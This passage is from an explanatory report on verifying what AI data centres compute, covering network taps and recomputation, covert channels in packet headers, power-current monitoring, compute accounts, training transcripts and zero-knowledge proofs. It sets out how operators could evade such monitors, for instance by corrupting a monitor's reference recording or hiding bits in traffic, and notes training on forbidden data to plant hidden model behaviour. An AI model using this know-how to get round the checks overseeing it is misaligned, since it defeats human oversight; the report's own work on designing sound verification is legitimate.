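Repairs would raise the same problem. Nvidia can cancel a compromised chip's certificate or issue new firmware on its own, and China is unlikely to accept a treaty that gives an American company either power. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could require a firmware update every three months and block the AI chip if none arrived. If both governments had to approve each update and one approval took four months, every chip under the agreement would be blocked for a month. The governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance to extend the deadline, but any known flaw would then stay unfixed for longer.

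## Can outsiders check what a data centre runs without trusting its chips?

Rival governments may never agree on a chip that both trust, so some engineers propose leaving the chips as they are and monitoring the cables that connect them to the outside world. The verifier would record what enters and leaves a group of servers, then re-run a small random sample of the work.

Cankaya sets out the most complete plan in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper, and asks readers to find mistakes in it. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American institute that wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development. The system is meant to be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts already on the market, and to cost less than 10% of what the hardware it monitors costs. These are design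 goals, and nobody has built the whole system.

### From a customer's question to an audit

Suppose a few hundred AI chips sit inside a guarded perimeter, and an optical fibre is their only connection to the outside. The operator says they only answer customers' questions with an approved model. One question would pass through the system like this:

1. The question arrives through the fibre and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap, a device that receives a copy of everything on the link, records both.
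2. The tap hashes the traffic in slices and sends only the hashes to the verifier. It does not interpret the traffic, so it can't tell where one question ends and the next begins.
3. The operator gets a copy of the same hashes and recalculates them from its own record of the traffic. This confirms that the tap sent the verifier nothing else.
4. The operator keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.
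5. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random.
6. The operator feeds the matching data and the model into a sealed room inside the data centre. Computers there check the data against the hashes, re-run the declared work and compare the result with the recorded answer.
7. The computers also check whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list. Only a short verdict leaves the room.

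The verifier never receives the model or the customer's question. The operator can't change the record afterwards, because the verifier receives the hashes before choosing the sample. If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the data match but the re-run gives a different answer, either the declaration was false or something broke, and the two sides have to investigate.

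Cankaya doubts that anyone could build a computer that both the operator and the verifier would trust, so the proposed room doesn't need one. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. The room holds at least three sets of computers from different suppliers. The operator trusts one set, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. All the sets receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. In 2025 *Verification for International AI Governance* had proposed a data centre that both sides would verify together. That is harder to achieve than Cankaya's design, in which both sides only have to inspect simple optical parts, such as a splitter made by fusing glass fibres so that light goes two ways.

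A small, secure computer may be too slow to re-run a large model. It can instead pass the work to an ordinary, untrusted AI chip without revealing the answer that the operator claimed. Even a sabotaged chip would then have to do the calculation properly to match that answer.

### Messages hidden in the traffic

An operator could try to smuggle results out inside traffic that looks normal. Every network message begins with a header containing addresses and technical numbers. Some of those numbers are arbitrary, so someone who controls them can use them to encode a secret message.

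*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four colleagues, describes a gateway that rewrites these numbers and evens out the timing of messages. An outsider could hijack the connection if some of the numbers were predictable, so the operator and the verifier generate those jointly with a coin-flip protocol. In a standard version, each side picks a random number, sends the other a hash of it, and reveals the number only after receiving the other's hash. They combine the two numbers in the same way as Clipper's two key parts, so neither side can steer the result. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

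The gateway prevents the secret export of results, but not secret work inside the data centre. It depends on guards to stop people from carrying out disks or laying a second cable. Some data will still leak, for instance through radio signals or power lines, but Cankaya thinks engineers could realistically keep the rate below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a password would take less than a second.

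The sealed room has to be much tighter, because it contains the verifier's computers and the operator's secrets. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. The verifier's computer could be programmed to leak one bit by reporting a false mismatch, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many mismatches to tolerate.

### Why the same work can give different numbers

Honest work can also fail to match when the computers re-run it. AI chips round their results as they add, so the order of the additions matters. Take a chip that keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

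```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4:   100.4 rounds to 100, and 100.4 rounds to 100 again

100 + (0.4 + 0.4):   100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101
```

Different chips and software can add the same numbers in different orders, and so can a single chip when the number of requests it processes at once (the batch size) changes. Because chips round their results, the order can change the total very slightly. A language model picks each word by comparing scores, so if two words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change the choice and then the rest of the answer.

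Cankaya proposes that the operator record the conditions that affect rounding, including the chip model, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. The computers in the room could then imitate the original chip's arithmetic exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model. The program was not designed for speed, so it is unclear how much computation a large model would require.

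Another method, DiFR, tolerates small differences. The verifier runs the question and the whole recorded answer through the declared model in one pass, which is quicker than generating the answer word by word. A statistical test then shows whether that model could plausibly have produced the answer. An occasional mismatch caused by a near-tie between two words isn't enough to fail the test, but if the operator secretly used a cheaper, less precise copy of the model, the mismatches would add up.

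A test that tolerates mismatches lets the operator hide some information in the output. If the operator could choose between two words at one position in every hundred without failing the test, a 1,000-word answer could carry about ten hidden bits. Cankaya prefers exact matching because it would remove that choice.

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose 0.1% of the declared segments are false and the verifier checks 3,000 at random:

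```
chance that one segment is honest   = 0.999
chance that all 3,000 are honest    = 0.999^3000 = about 5%
chance of finding at least one lie  = about 95%
```

Cankaya's figures for other sample sizes show how quickly the odds improve:

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
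| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Over 99.9% |

A huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one, because the calculation does not depend on the total number of segments. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's system, gives the rule that if all *n* random checks pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 3/*n* of the traffic is false.

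But 0.1% of a huge data centre is still a lot. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) answer 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% would be 17 million requests. This may be tolerable if the rule limits training, since 0.1% of the chips is 200, and they would need about four years to perform 10²⁵ operations. However, 17 million unnoticed answers a day is far too many if the rule forbids using AI to plan cyberattacks.

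The 95% also holds only if the computers recognise every false segment they re-run. If they miss half of them, the chance of catching the operator falls to 78%. Repeating the checks helps the verifier, because an operator who wants to cheat in secret has to escape detection every day. If only 0.01% of segments are false, 3,000 checks a day have a 26% chance of finding one on the first day, but over 99.9% after 29 days.

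A failed check doesn't reveal its cause, though, which could be cheating, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. If one honest check in 10,000 fails by accident, 3,000 checks a day would produce a false alarm about every three days. Cankaya points out that operators have little to fear if they can always blame a malfunction, but that treating every malfunction as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. The working paper calls for an agreed procedure for investigating failures, but leaves the details to others.

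### Measuring the electric current

Taps and sealed rooms are complicated. A current sensor is much simpler and doesn't read any data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that goes around a power cable and measures the current without cutting the cable. The coil recorded 23.4 hours of current flowing into a GPU while it was idle, training or doing inference.

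A program then learned the current's patterns during the permitted activities, idle time and inference, and flagged anything different. It needed no examples of training or cheating. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained prohibited training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in any of five ways. When it monitored the current continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

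This is a clear advance on the workload classifier described earlier, whose 95% accuracy nobody had tested against disguised work. But Kimpson devised the five disguises used here, and an operator with more money and time could look for others.

The false alarms are a bigger problem than they first appear. If 10,000 GPUs each had a monitor with the same false-alarm rate, the verifier would get about 1,100 false alarms an hour:

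```
10,000 GPUs / 8.8 hours per false alarm = about 1,100 an hour
```

This estimate is naive because one false alarm is too few to calculate a reliable rate. Kimpson's result is statistically compatible with anything from about 30 to 6,300 false alarms an hour across 10,000 GPUs.

A single alarm is therefore very weak evidence of secret training. Suppose ten of the 10,000 GPUs are secretly training and each sets off one alarm in an hour. Those ten real alarms would be mixed with more than 1,100 false ones, so any given alarm would have less than a 1% chance of being real.

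A pattern of alarms would be much more informative than a single alarm. Secret training on 1,000 GPUs could set off 1,000 alarms within seconds, while the naive estimate is only about 19 false alarms a minute. But a software update might also change the current in many GPUs at once, so a large burst would justify an investigation but would not prove cheating.

The monitor also depends on an accurate reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of later idle time. Anyone would notice that mistake, but a corrupt recording is more dangerous. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording "permitted" work, the monitor can learn to accept training and later raise no alarm when it happens.

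The verifier therefore has to know what the GPU was really doing during the recording, which is the same problem the monitor is supposed to solve. Recomputation could help, since the verifier could re-run a random sample of the work from those hours. New models or chips would probably need new recordings.

### The pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing

Two companies are now trying to turn these ideas into working equipment. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system from network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and on memory wipes, which force a server to overwrite everything it has stored.

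The other company, Lucid Computing, is a start-up setting up a test site at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 chips each. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. Unlike Cankaya, it relies partly on the chips' own attestation, along with power measurements and network monitoring.

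The institute's security team will try to break the system. Lucid can't review the team's plan beforehand, and the two have to agree on publication rules before testing starts, so that bad results are published too. Few verification tools have had such a good arrangement for testing against cheating.

Lucid's targets are modest. One is to use the chips' power use to estimate how much computing they do, with an error of at most 10%. For 10,000 chips, a 10% error equals the work of 1,000, so the power reading would need support from other evidence. Lucid says it is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

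Lucid also reports that Amodo's review of the whole field found that work on securing the recomputation computers and on proving that taps are correctly installed was not on track. Hostile testing of recomputation had not begun. Both companies want funding for this work, which gives them a reason to stress the gaps.

### Accounts of computing power

Auditors could start with a much less technical method. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on 17 November, proposes that AI companies publish accounts of their computing power, as they do for their finances. Dean and Larsen work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its "AI 2027" scenario.

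Each company would log every job, including who started it, when it ran and on what kind of chip. It would sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals for each, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In Dean and Larsen's made-up example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% for research that does not improve capabilities. Governments or the companies themselves could then limit the share used to make AI more capable. In a later summary, Larsen and Dean roughly estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, by a year.

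In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any attempt to slow AI needs verified disclosures of how companies use their computing power, because a company could break nearly any rule, even one that doesn't mention computing power, on computers that nobody monitors. One alternative to capping the compute used for AI R&D is a deployment lag, under which companies could use only models that are at least, say, six months old for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as similar to lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. To check compliance with a lag, an auditor would still have to know which model every internal research job had used.

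Dean and Larsen admit that their basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They worry most that a company could use computing power outside its accounts or label capabilities research as something else. They think that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reports 15% might really be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

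The accounts start from the company's own logs, so they have almost the same oracle problem as blockchains. Taps or current sensors could give the auditor a second record to compare with the logs, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's books with their own measurements.

### Is it enough to verify inference?

A treaty could allow inference and forbid large training runs, so that people could keep using existing AI while developers stopped building stronger systems. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out that the same chips can do both, so governments would have to check an operator's claim that it runs only inference.

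Inference is easier to check than training. Answering a question is a short job that a small computer can re-run, and Cankaya's taps need to surround only a few hundred chips. A training run may occupy the whole data centre for weeks, with long stretches between saved copies of the model. The taps would have to surround the entire cluster or handle the enormous traffic between its chips.

A simpler control would be to limit the speed of that traffic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes limits on the speed of connections between chips. These would hinder training more than inference, because training normally requires chips to exchange large updates to the model, while inference sends mostly text in and out. At 10 megabytes a second, an update of a trillion bytes would take about 28 hours to send. But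 newer training methods need far less communication, so a limit that works today may soon be too high.

The main objection is that inference and training overlap. In reinforcement learning, a form of training that developers now use heavily, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. The attempts are inference, so a rule that permits unlimited inference also permits much of the work of training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that current prototypes for verifying inference would probably be ineffective for this reason.

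The same article proposes remedies, including memory wipes every few minutes and recomputation strict enough to leave almost no room for hidden messages. It estimates that any one of these would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Developers would then need at least a year to find a way around it, if they could, unless AI greatly sped up their research. That exception matters because the July statement asked governments to help pace AI research done by AI.

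The remedies are also not yet practical. Cankaya estimates that wiping the fast memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their disks would take hours. If wiping took up most of the day, the servers would have little time left for customers' work.

Cankaya wants to go beyond inference and capture enough evidence to identify every job. Inspectors could then check compliance with rules written later, including rules about what people use an approved model for. Software would have to judge the meaning of each sampled job. A commenter on the online version of the draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, worried that this would raise so many false alarms that a cheating operator could persuade the verifier to ignore them. Cankaya also asks readers whether the system is meant to do too much.

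Verifying inference is still worth doing first, because a record that can't reliably cover inference won't cover training either. But governments should not assume that "inference only" means "no training" until someone has tested the extra controls. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reasonably concludes that a treaty pausing training today would probably require shutting data centres down, and that verification tools could later let them reopen.

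### Taps, current sensors and accounts on the six tests

| Test | Taps and recomputation | Current monitoring | Compute accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that matters to a decision | Yes | Yes, if training is banned | Partly |
| Sound link from record to fact | Partly | Partly | Partly, with strong audits |
| Trial against a cheat | Not yet | Partly | Not yet |
| Better than the simplest alternative | Yes between rivals, if it works | Unclear | Yes, as a first step |
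| People with reason to install it and act | Unclear | Unclear | Partly |
| Repair after a failure | Partly | Probably | Yes |

The accounts score only "partly" on the first test because Dean and Larsen can't precisely define research that makes AI more capable. A safety experiment, for example, might also teach a developer how to build a stronger model. Politicians' aim of pacing AI is even vaguer, and Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows" what it would mean. Taps could help verify a clear rule, but someone would have to define it first.

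All three tools cover only declared computing power, so a verifier would still need chip registers, intelligence and whistleblowers.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes the simpler alternative of stationing inspectors beside employees, where they could question staff and examine the hardware. This would probably be enough for a government that regulates its own companies. A rival state would be far less willing to let foreign inspectors read its code, so a system that releases only hashes and verdicts could be worth the extra trouble there. Even so, War on the Rocks warns that each additional assurance may expose valuable information, and that hiding that information leaves more uncertainty.

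Operators have little reason to install taps unless a government requires them. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* suggests that taps could have a commercial use in proving to customers that they are getting the model they paid for. That could keep part of the technology in use between treaties, but a customer would not need a sealed room with three sets of computers. The IFP recommends that the US government and industry form a consortium to develop verification tools and build a fully verifiable data centre, which would at least give the engineers a first customer.

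Accounts are the easiest to repair, since an auditor can correct a category or demand a better log. The software in Cankaya's sealed room can also be replaced, and inspectors could re-examine old traffic with the new version if the operator had kept it. The taps are harder to fix because Cankaya wants them to do one simple job in hardware, to give attackers as little as possible to exploit. If someone broke the hash function, engineers might have to replace every tap, and both governments would have to inspect the new ones. In the worst case, the operator could also invent innocent traffic that matched the old hashes, unless the taps had recorded a second hash with a different method from the start.

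## Can cryptography prove how a model was trained?

Rules on training often concern events months in the past, such as how much computing power a developer used or which data went into the model. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Cryptographers have proposed two alternatives to self-reporting. The developer could keep a hashed record of the run, known as a training transcript, and let a verifier re-run parts of the training, or it could produce a zero-knowledge proof that the training was done correctly, without revealing the data or the weights.

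### Re-running part of a training run

A model with a single weight is enough to show how a transcript works. The model multiplies its input by the weight, and the developer trains it on two examples: an input of 1 should give 2, and an input of 2 should give 4. After each example, the program corrects the weight:

```
error      = right answer - (old weight x input)
new weight = old weight + 0.1 x error x input

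step 1:  input 1, answer 2    error 2.000    weight 0      becomes 0.2
step 2:  input 2, answer 4    error 3.600    weight 0.2    becomes 0.92
step 3:  input 1, answer 2    error 1.080    weight 0.92   becomes 1.028
step 4:  input 2, answer 4    error 1.944    weight 1.028  becomes 1.4168
```

The developer and the verifier then proceed as follows:

1. Before training, the developer sends the verifier hashes of the code, the starting weight and the examples in the order of use.
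2. After every step, it sends a hash of the new weight.
3. When training is over, the verifier picks a step at random, say step 3.
4. The developer hands over the code, the example and the weights before and after that step. The verifier checks them against the hashes.
5. The verifier re-runs the step and compares its own result with 1.028.

If the developer had secretly trained on a wrong answer of 3 in step 3, the weight would have become 1.128, but the verifier's re-run with the declared example would still give 1.028.

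In a real training run, the developer only occasionally saves a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the model's billions of weights. The verifier therefore re-runs all the training between two checkpoints. It usually has to accept small differences in the resulting weights, because different chips round numbers differently.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Proof-of-Learning* for two other purposes, settling disputes over stolen models and catching unreliable machines when a developer shares out training among strangers. The developer has to keep extra records but doesn't have to change the model or the training method. Jia and colleagues argued that a thief who had only the finished weights couldn't easily work backwards to a plausible training history, because reversing the training steps takes at least as much work as training.

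Later work showed that a dishonest developer could forge early versions of these records. In response, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed two further checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer has to commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, so it can't pick a convenient one afterwards. The verifier also tests whether a checkpoint does unusually well on the examples the developer claims to have just used, as models briefly do after seeing an example. If it doesn't, the claim is probably false. In their experiments, Choi and colleagues caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research. Researchers are still developing new versions, such as *OVIG* (2026), which uses the corrections made during training as evidence.

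Also in 2023, Yonadav Shavit adapted transcripts to arms control in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a hash of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to match each saved hash to a declared run. A hash that matched no declared run would point to a hidden one, but inspectors could only check chips they knew about.

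### Keeping the transcript secret

Re-running a segment requires the data and the weights, which are usually the developer's most valuable secrets. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggested proof-of-learning as a way for a public data trust to check that a developer had trained only on the trust's data, but conceded that developers might be reluctant for commercial reasons to share their transcripts.

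Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, move the re-run into a trusted execution environment on the developer's side. Their system, AFTune, is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a secret model on their data. AFTune divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps, and hashes the values at the edges of each block. The customer later picks some blocks, the trusted execution environment re-runs them, and the customer learns only whether the results match.

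This record-keeping made training 11–36% slower on models with 8 and 14 billion weights. The larger model also needed at least 179 GB of storage for every 2,048 training examples, or about 87 TB for a million. Checking one block of either model took 21 seconds to two minutes. Jin and colleagues assume that nobody can break into the trusted execution environment.

### From a training step to equations

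A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to re-run anything. Written as equations, step 3 of the small example becomes:

```
prediction = old weight x input
error      = right answer - prediction
new weight = old weight + 0.1 x error x input
```

The verifier knows the equations but not the numbers in them. The developer commits to every number, including intermediate ones such as the error, and then proves that the numbers satisfy the equations.

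A real training step contains trillions of multiplications, most of them in long sums. Many proof systems check such sums with the sumcheck protocol, which replaces one enormous addition with a short series of questions. Suppose the developer has committed to this table and claims that its entries add up to 17:

```
           column 0    column 1
row 0         3           5
row 1         2           7
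```

1. The developer sends the row totals, 8 and 9. The verifier checks that they add up to 17.
2. The verifier treats the two totals as points on a straight line and picks a random row further along it, say row 4. The line gives 8 + 4 × (9 − 8) = 12.
3. The developer extends each column to row 4 in the same way. Column 0 gives 3 + 4 × (2 − 3) = −1, and column 1 gives 5 + 4 × (7 − 5) = 13. The verifier checks that these add up to 12.
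4. The verifier picks a random column, say column 3, where the line through −1 and 13 gives −1 + 3 × 14 = 41. The developer must now prove that the committed table, extended to row 4 and column 3, really gives 41.

If the developer had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to send false row totals, such as 8 and 10. The line through those totals gives 16 at row 4, but the true value is 12. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false line almost never gives the right value at a row chosen at random from a huge range. The developer must then defend a false claim in the next round, and the final comparison with the committed table exposes it. A table of a billion numbers needs only about 30 rounds. Practical systems use curves as well as straight lines, and disguise the developer's answers so that the verifier learns nothing about the table.

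Some parts of a model use functions that are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. For these, the two sides agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the developer proves that every pair it used is in the table.

### Why proving is slow

The verifier's job is short, but the developer has to process every number in the computation, usually several times. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give four reasons for the cost:

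- AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, but many proof systems calculate with whole numbers of about 256 bits.
- The proof has to cover every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model used about 2.9 TB of chip memory in total, which fitted on an 80 GB chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.
- The developer must also commit to all these values.
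- If the values don't fit in the chip's memory, the software has to keep moving them in and out.

Training is harder to prove than inference. The proof has to include the weight updates as well as the predictions, and a training run has a great many steps, each of which depends on the one before. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, adds that training often involves random choices, which the proof must also cover.

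Rounding causes a further problem. The usual proof systems work with exact whole numbers, so they prove a rounded copy of the training run instead of the calculation the chips performed. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that a claimed result is close to the exact one, even though both sides round as they go. Every check has to allow a small error, and a cheat could exploit that allowance each time. The protocol sets the limits so that a large error in the result is almost certainly still detectable at the last check. This is a theoretical advance, and nobody has yet shown that it makes proofs of training practical.

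### What the newest proofs cost

The best results since 2025 are for fine-tuning with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to the model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves each training step, including the changes to the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also combines the proofs of all the steps into one. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proves the result of a test on the finished model. The table includes two systems from 2024, Kaizen and ZKAudit, with figures that Liang and colleagues took from the original papers. Xia and colleagues measured the figures for *VeriLoRA*. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are not directly comparable.

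| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10.1 million | 882 s | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 s | 9 kB | 0.006 s |
| *VeriLoRA* | One LoRA step | 7 billion | 253 s | Not reported | 40 s |
| *VeriLoRA* | One LoRA step | 13 billion | 327 s | Not reported | 47 s |
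| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | A LoRA run | Not reported | 17–31 s a step | 4.1 MB for the run | 0.18 s for the run |
| Liang and colleagues | A test of the finished model | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | 17–20 MB | About 0.4 s |

Xia and colleagues calculate that proving the 7-billion-weight step took 11,100 times as long as simply running it. That ratio is probably too high. It implies that running the step took 0.023 seconds, but the chip they used, an Nvidia A100, would need about eight times that long to do the arithmetic even at full speed. *VeriLoRA* puts the ratio at about 1,000, which is more plausible.

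Even at that ratio, a verifier with access to the data could re-run the step in much less than the 40 seconds it takes to check the proof. This system's only advantage over a transcript is that it keeps the data secret.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* is more encouraging. At 17 seconds a step, proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take about two days, and a laptop could check the final proof in a fifth of a second. These times may already be acceptable for a bank or hospital that needs evidence of how a supplier adapted a model. But the size of the model is unknown, so it is unclear how far the result would apply to larger ones.

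The method from Liang and colleagues proves a finished model's test score rather than how the model was trained, so the work involved doesn't depend on the length of the training run. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses the test, and the developer proves the score. Liang and colleagues tested the method by measuring a model's parts separately, on made-up numbers, and adding up the results. A regulator who cares about what a model can do might find a proven score more useful than a proof of the model's history, but the score can't show which data or how much computing power went into the model.

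### A frontier run on today's figures

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100 chips, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. The 7-billion-weight result above gives a rough idea of what it would take to prove such a run. A LoRA step needs about four operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), and the measured step covered 2,048 tokens.

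```
one proved step:    4 x 7 billion x 2,048 = 5.7 x 10^13 operations
steps needed:       3.8 x 10^25 / 5.7 x 10^13 = 6.7 x 10^11
proving time:       6.7 x 10^11 x 253 s = 1.7 x 10^14 s on one chip
on 16,384 chips:    1.0 x 10^10 s = about 330 years
```

The training itself would take 67 days at the rate used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so proving it would take about 1,800 times as long.

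The calculation assumes that proving time grows in proportion to the number of operations, that the work divides perfectly among the chips, and that a much larger model would somehow fit in their memory. It also assumes that full training takes no longer to prove per operation than LoRA. This makes the estimate lower than it should be, because LoRA leaves most of the weights unchanged and the developer can reuse its commitment to them, while full training changes every weight at every step. On the other hand, the measurement used an A100, which is older and slower than an H100. Even if the true time were ten times shorter than the estimate, proving would still take 33 years.

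### Will proofs become cheap?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs are expensive because of how people have designed them. They cite a 2025 estimate that proving would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, and propose a system that would add 2–10%. They think a working version could be ready in about three years, around mid-2029.

The system combines a transcript with a zero-knowledge proof. The developer first commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model. During training, the chips publish hashes of selected intermediate values at every step. The auditor installs network taps between the servers, because otherwise the developer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place. The auditor then picks a step and some random entries in it. The developer re-runs that step on its own chips and proves in zero knowledge that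 the chosen entries match the hashes and were computed correctly, including the rounding. If at least 1% of all entries are wrong, checking 4,605 random ones is practically certain to expose an error.

The proposal saves money mainly by proving only a small sample of the work, so it gives a weaker guarantee than a proof of the whole run. Like Cankaya's random checks, it could easily miss a violation confined to a few steps. Such a miss matters little when enforcing a limit on computing power, but a few steps of training on forbidden data might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

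The 2–10% is also an extrapolation. Most of it comes from making chips give identical results every time, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated from a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips. With one common way of splitting a large model between chips, the existing settings for identical results cut the chips' communication speed by 64–89%, which the estimate leaves out. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, both of which developers now rely on heavily. It also doesn't yet cover training spread over several data centres, which they may not rely on as heavily.

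Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The one they call riskiest is proving backpropagation (the calculation of how to correct each weight) for a model with at least a million weights. They write that nobody has done this, presumably meaning in the chips' own arithmetic, since Kaizen did it for ten million weights in rounded arithmetic.

Better hardware could also help, but speeding up one part of a proof often makes another part the bottleneck. Xia and colleagues cite a system that made the sumcheck part about eight times faster but the whole proof at most 1.64 times faster. They also made four changes to software for proving inference, which reduced the total time from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed, only three were tested on AI models, all of an older type than today's language models.

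The most dramatic claim is from Attestable, a company that reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-weight model on a single H100. That would still be roughly 120 times slower than an H100's useful speed, and it covers inference, which is easier to prove than training. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a commentary by the IT firm noze, notes that as of 12 August 2026 outsiders could not re-run the benchmark and Attestable had not said which proof system it used.

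Proofs for fine-tuning will probably become practical well before proofs for whole frontier training runs. The computation needed to produce a proof could still fall by a factor of ten or more, but a frontier developer would need it to fall by a factor of more than a thousand. For now, sampling is the only credible way to close most of that gap.

### Training inside a trusted execution environment

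A developer could instead train the model inside a trusted execution environment and have the chips attest to the code and data, without proving the mathematics. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10–13% for training on an eight-chip Blackwell server, which is far less overhead than a full zero-knowledge proof adds. The slowdown was much larger on older hardware, where Jin and colleagues took 211 seconds instead of 7 to train a small image model entirely inside a trusted execution environment.

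| Method | Extra cost to the developer | What the verifier sees | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, re-run by the verifier | Record-keeping and storage | Data and weights for the sampled segments | Its own computers |
| Transcript, re-run in a protected processor | 11–36% in fine-tuning tests | Only the result of each check, if the developer supplies the data | The chipmaker and the chip's defences |
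| Whole run in a trusted execution environment | 10–13% on one server, unmeasured on a large cluster | A signed report | The chipmaker and the chip's defences |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | About 1,000 times the training cost | The proof and, in most designs, the training method | The mathematics and the proof software |

A clear advantage of zero-knowledge proofs is that the verifier doesn't need to trust an American chipmaker or worry about who owns the building. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs generally hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. The private description proposed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is meant to solve this.

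A regulator inside one country would probably choose the trusted execution environment, and two rival states would prefer a proof if they could afford one.

### These inputs produced these weights

A valid proof of a whole training run shows that specific data and code, run from a specific starting point, produced specific weights. The proof can include a running total of the operations, which makes it valuable to a regulator with a compute threshold.

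Like the other checks on declared computing power, the proof does not rule out a second, hidden run. A developer could also stop just below the threshold, prove that run, and then continue from its weights in what it calls a separate project. A rule would have to add up the computing power used in every run that led to the model to prevent this.

A cryptographic proof of training does not show that the data were lawful or safe. A hash identifies a file of stolen books as reliably as a file of licensed ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public filter would flag less than a certain share of the data, but such a proof is only as reliable as the filter, and developers could disguise material to get past it.

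A proof of training also doesn't show how the model will behave, which its own developers often can't predict. Even a proof about the finished model can mislead. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a company picks weights that make a large model do only the work of a small one, while the proof that the large model produced the answer remains valid.

### Transcripts and proofs on the six tests

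| Test | Transcripts | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that matters to a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Sound link from record to fact | Partly | Partly |
| Trial against a cheat | Partly | Not yet |
| Better than the simplest alternative | Yes | Only if secrecy is essential |
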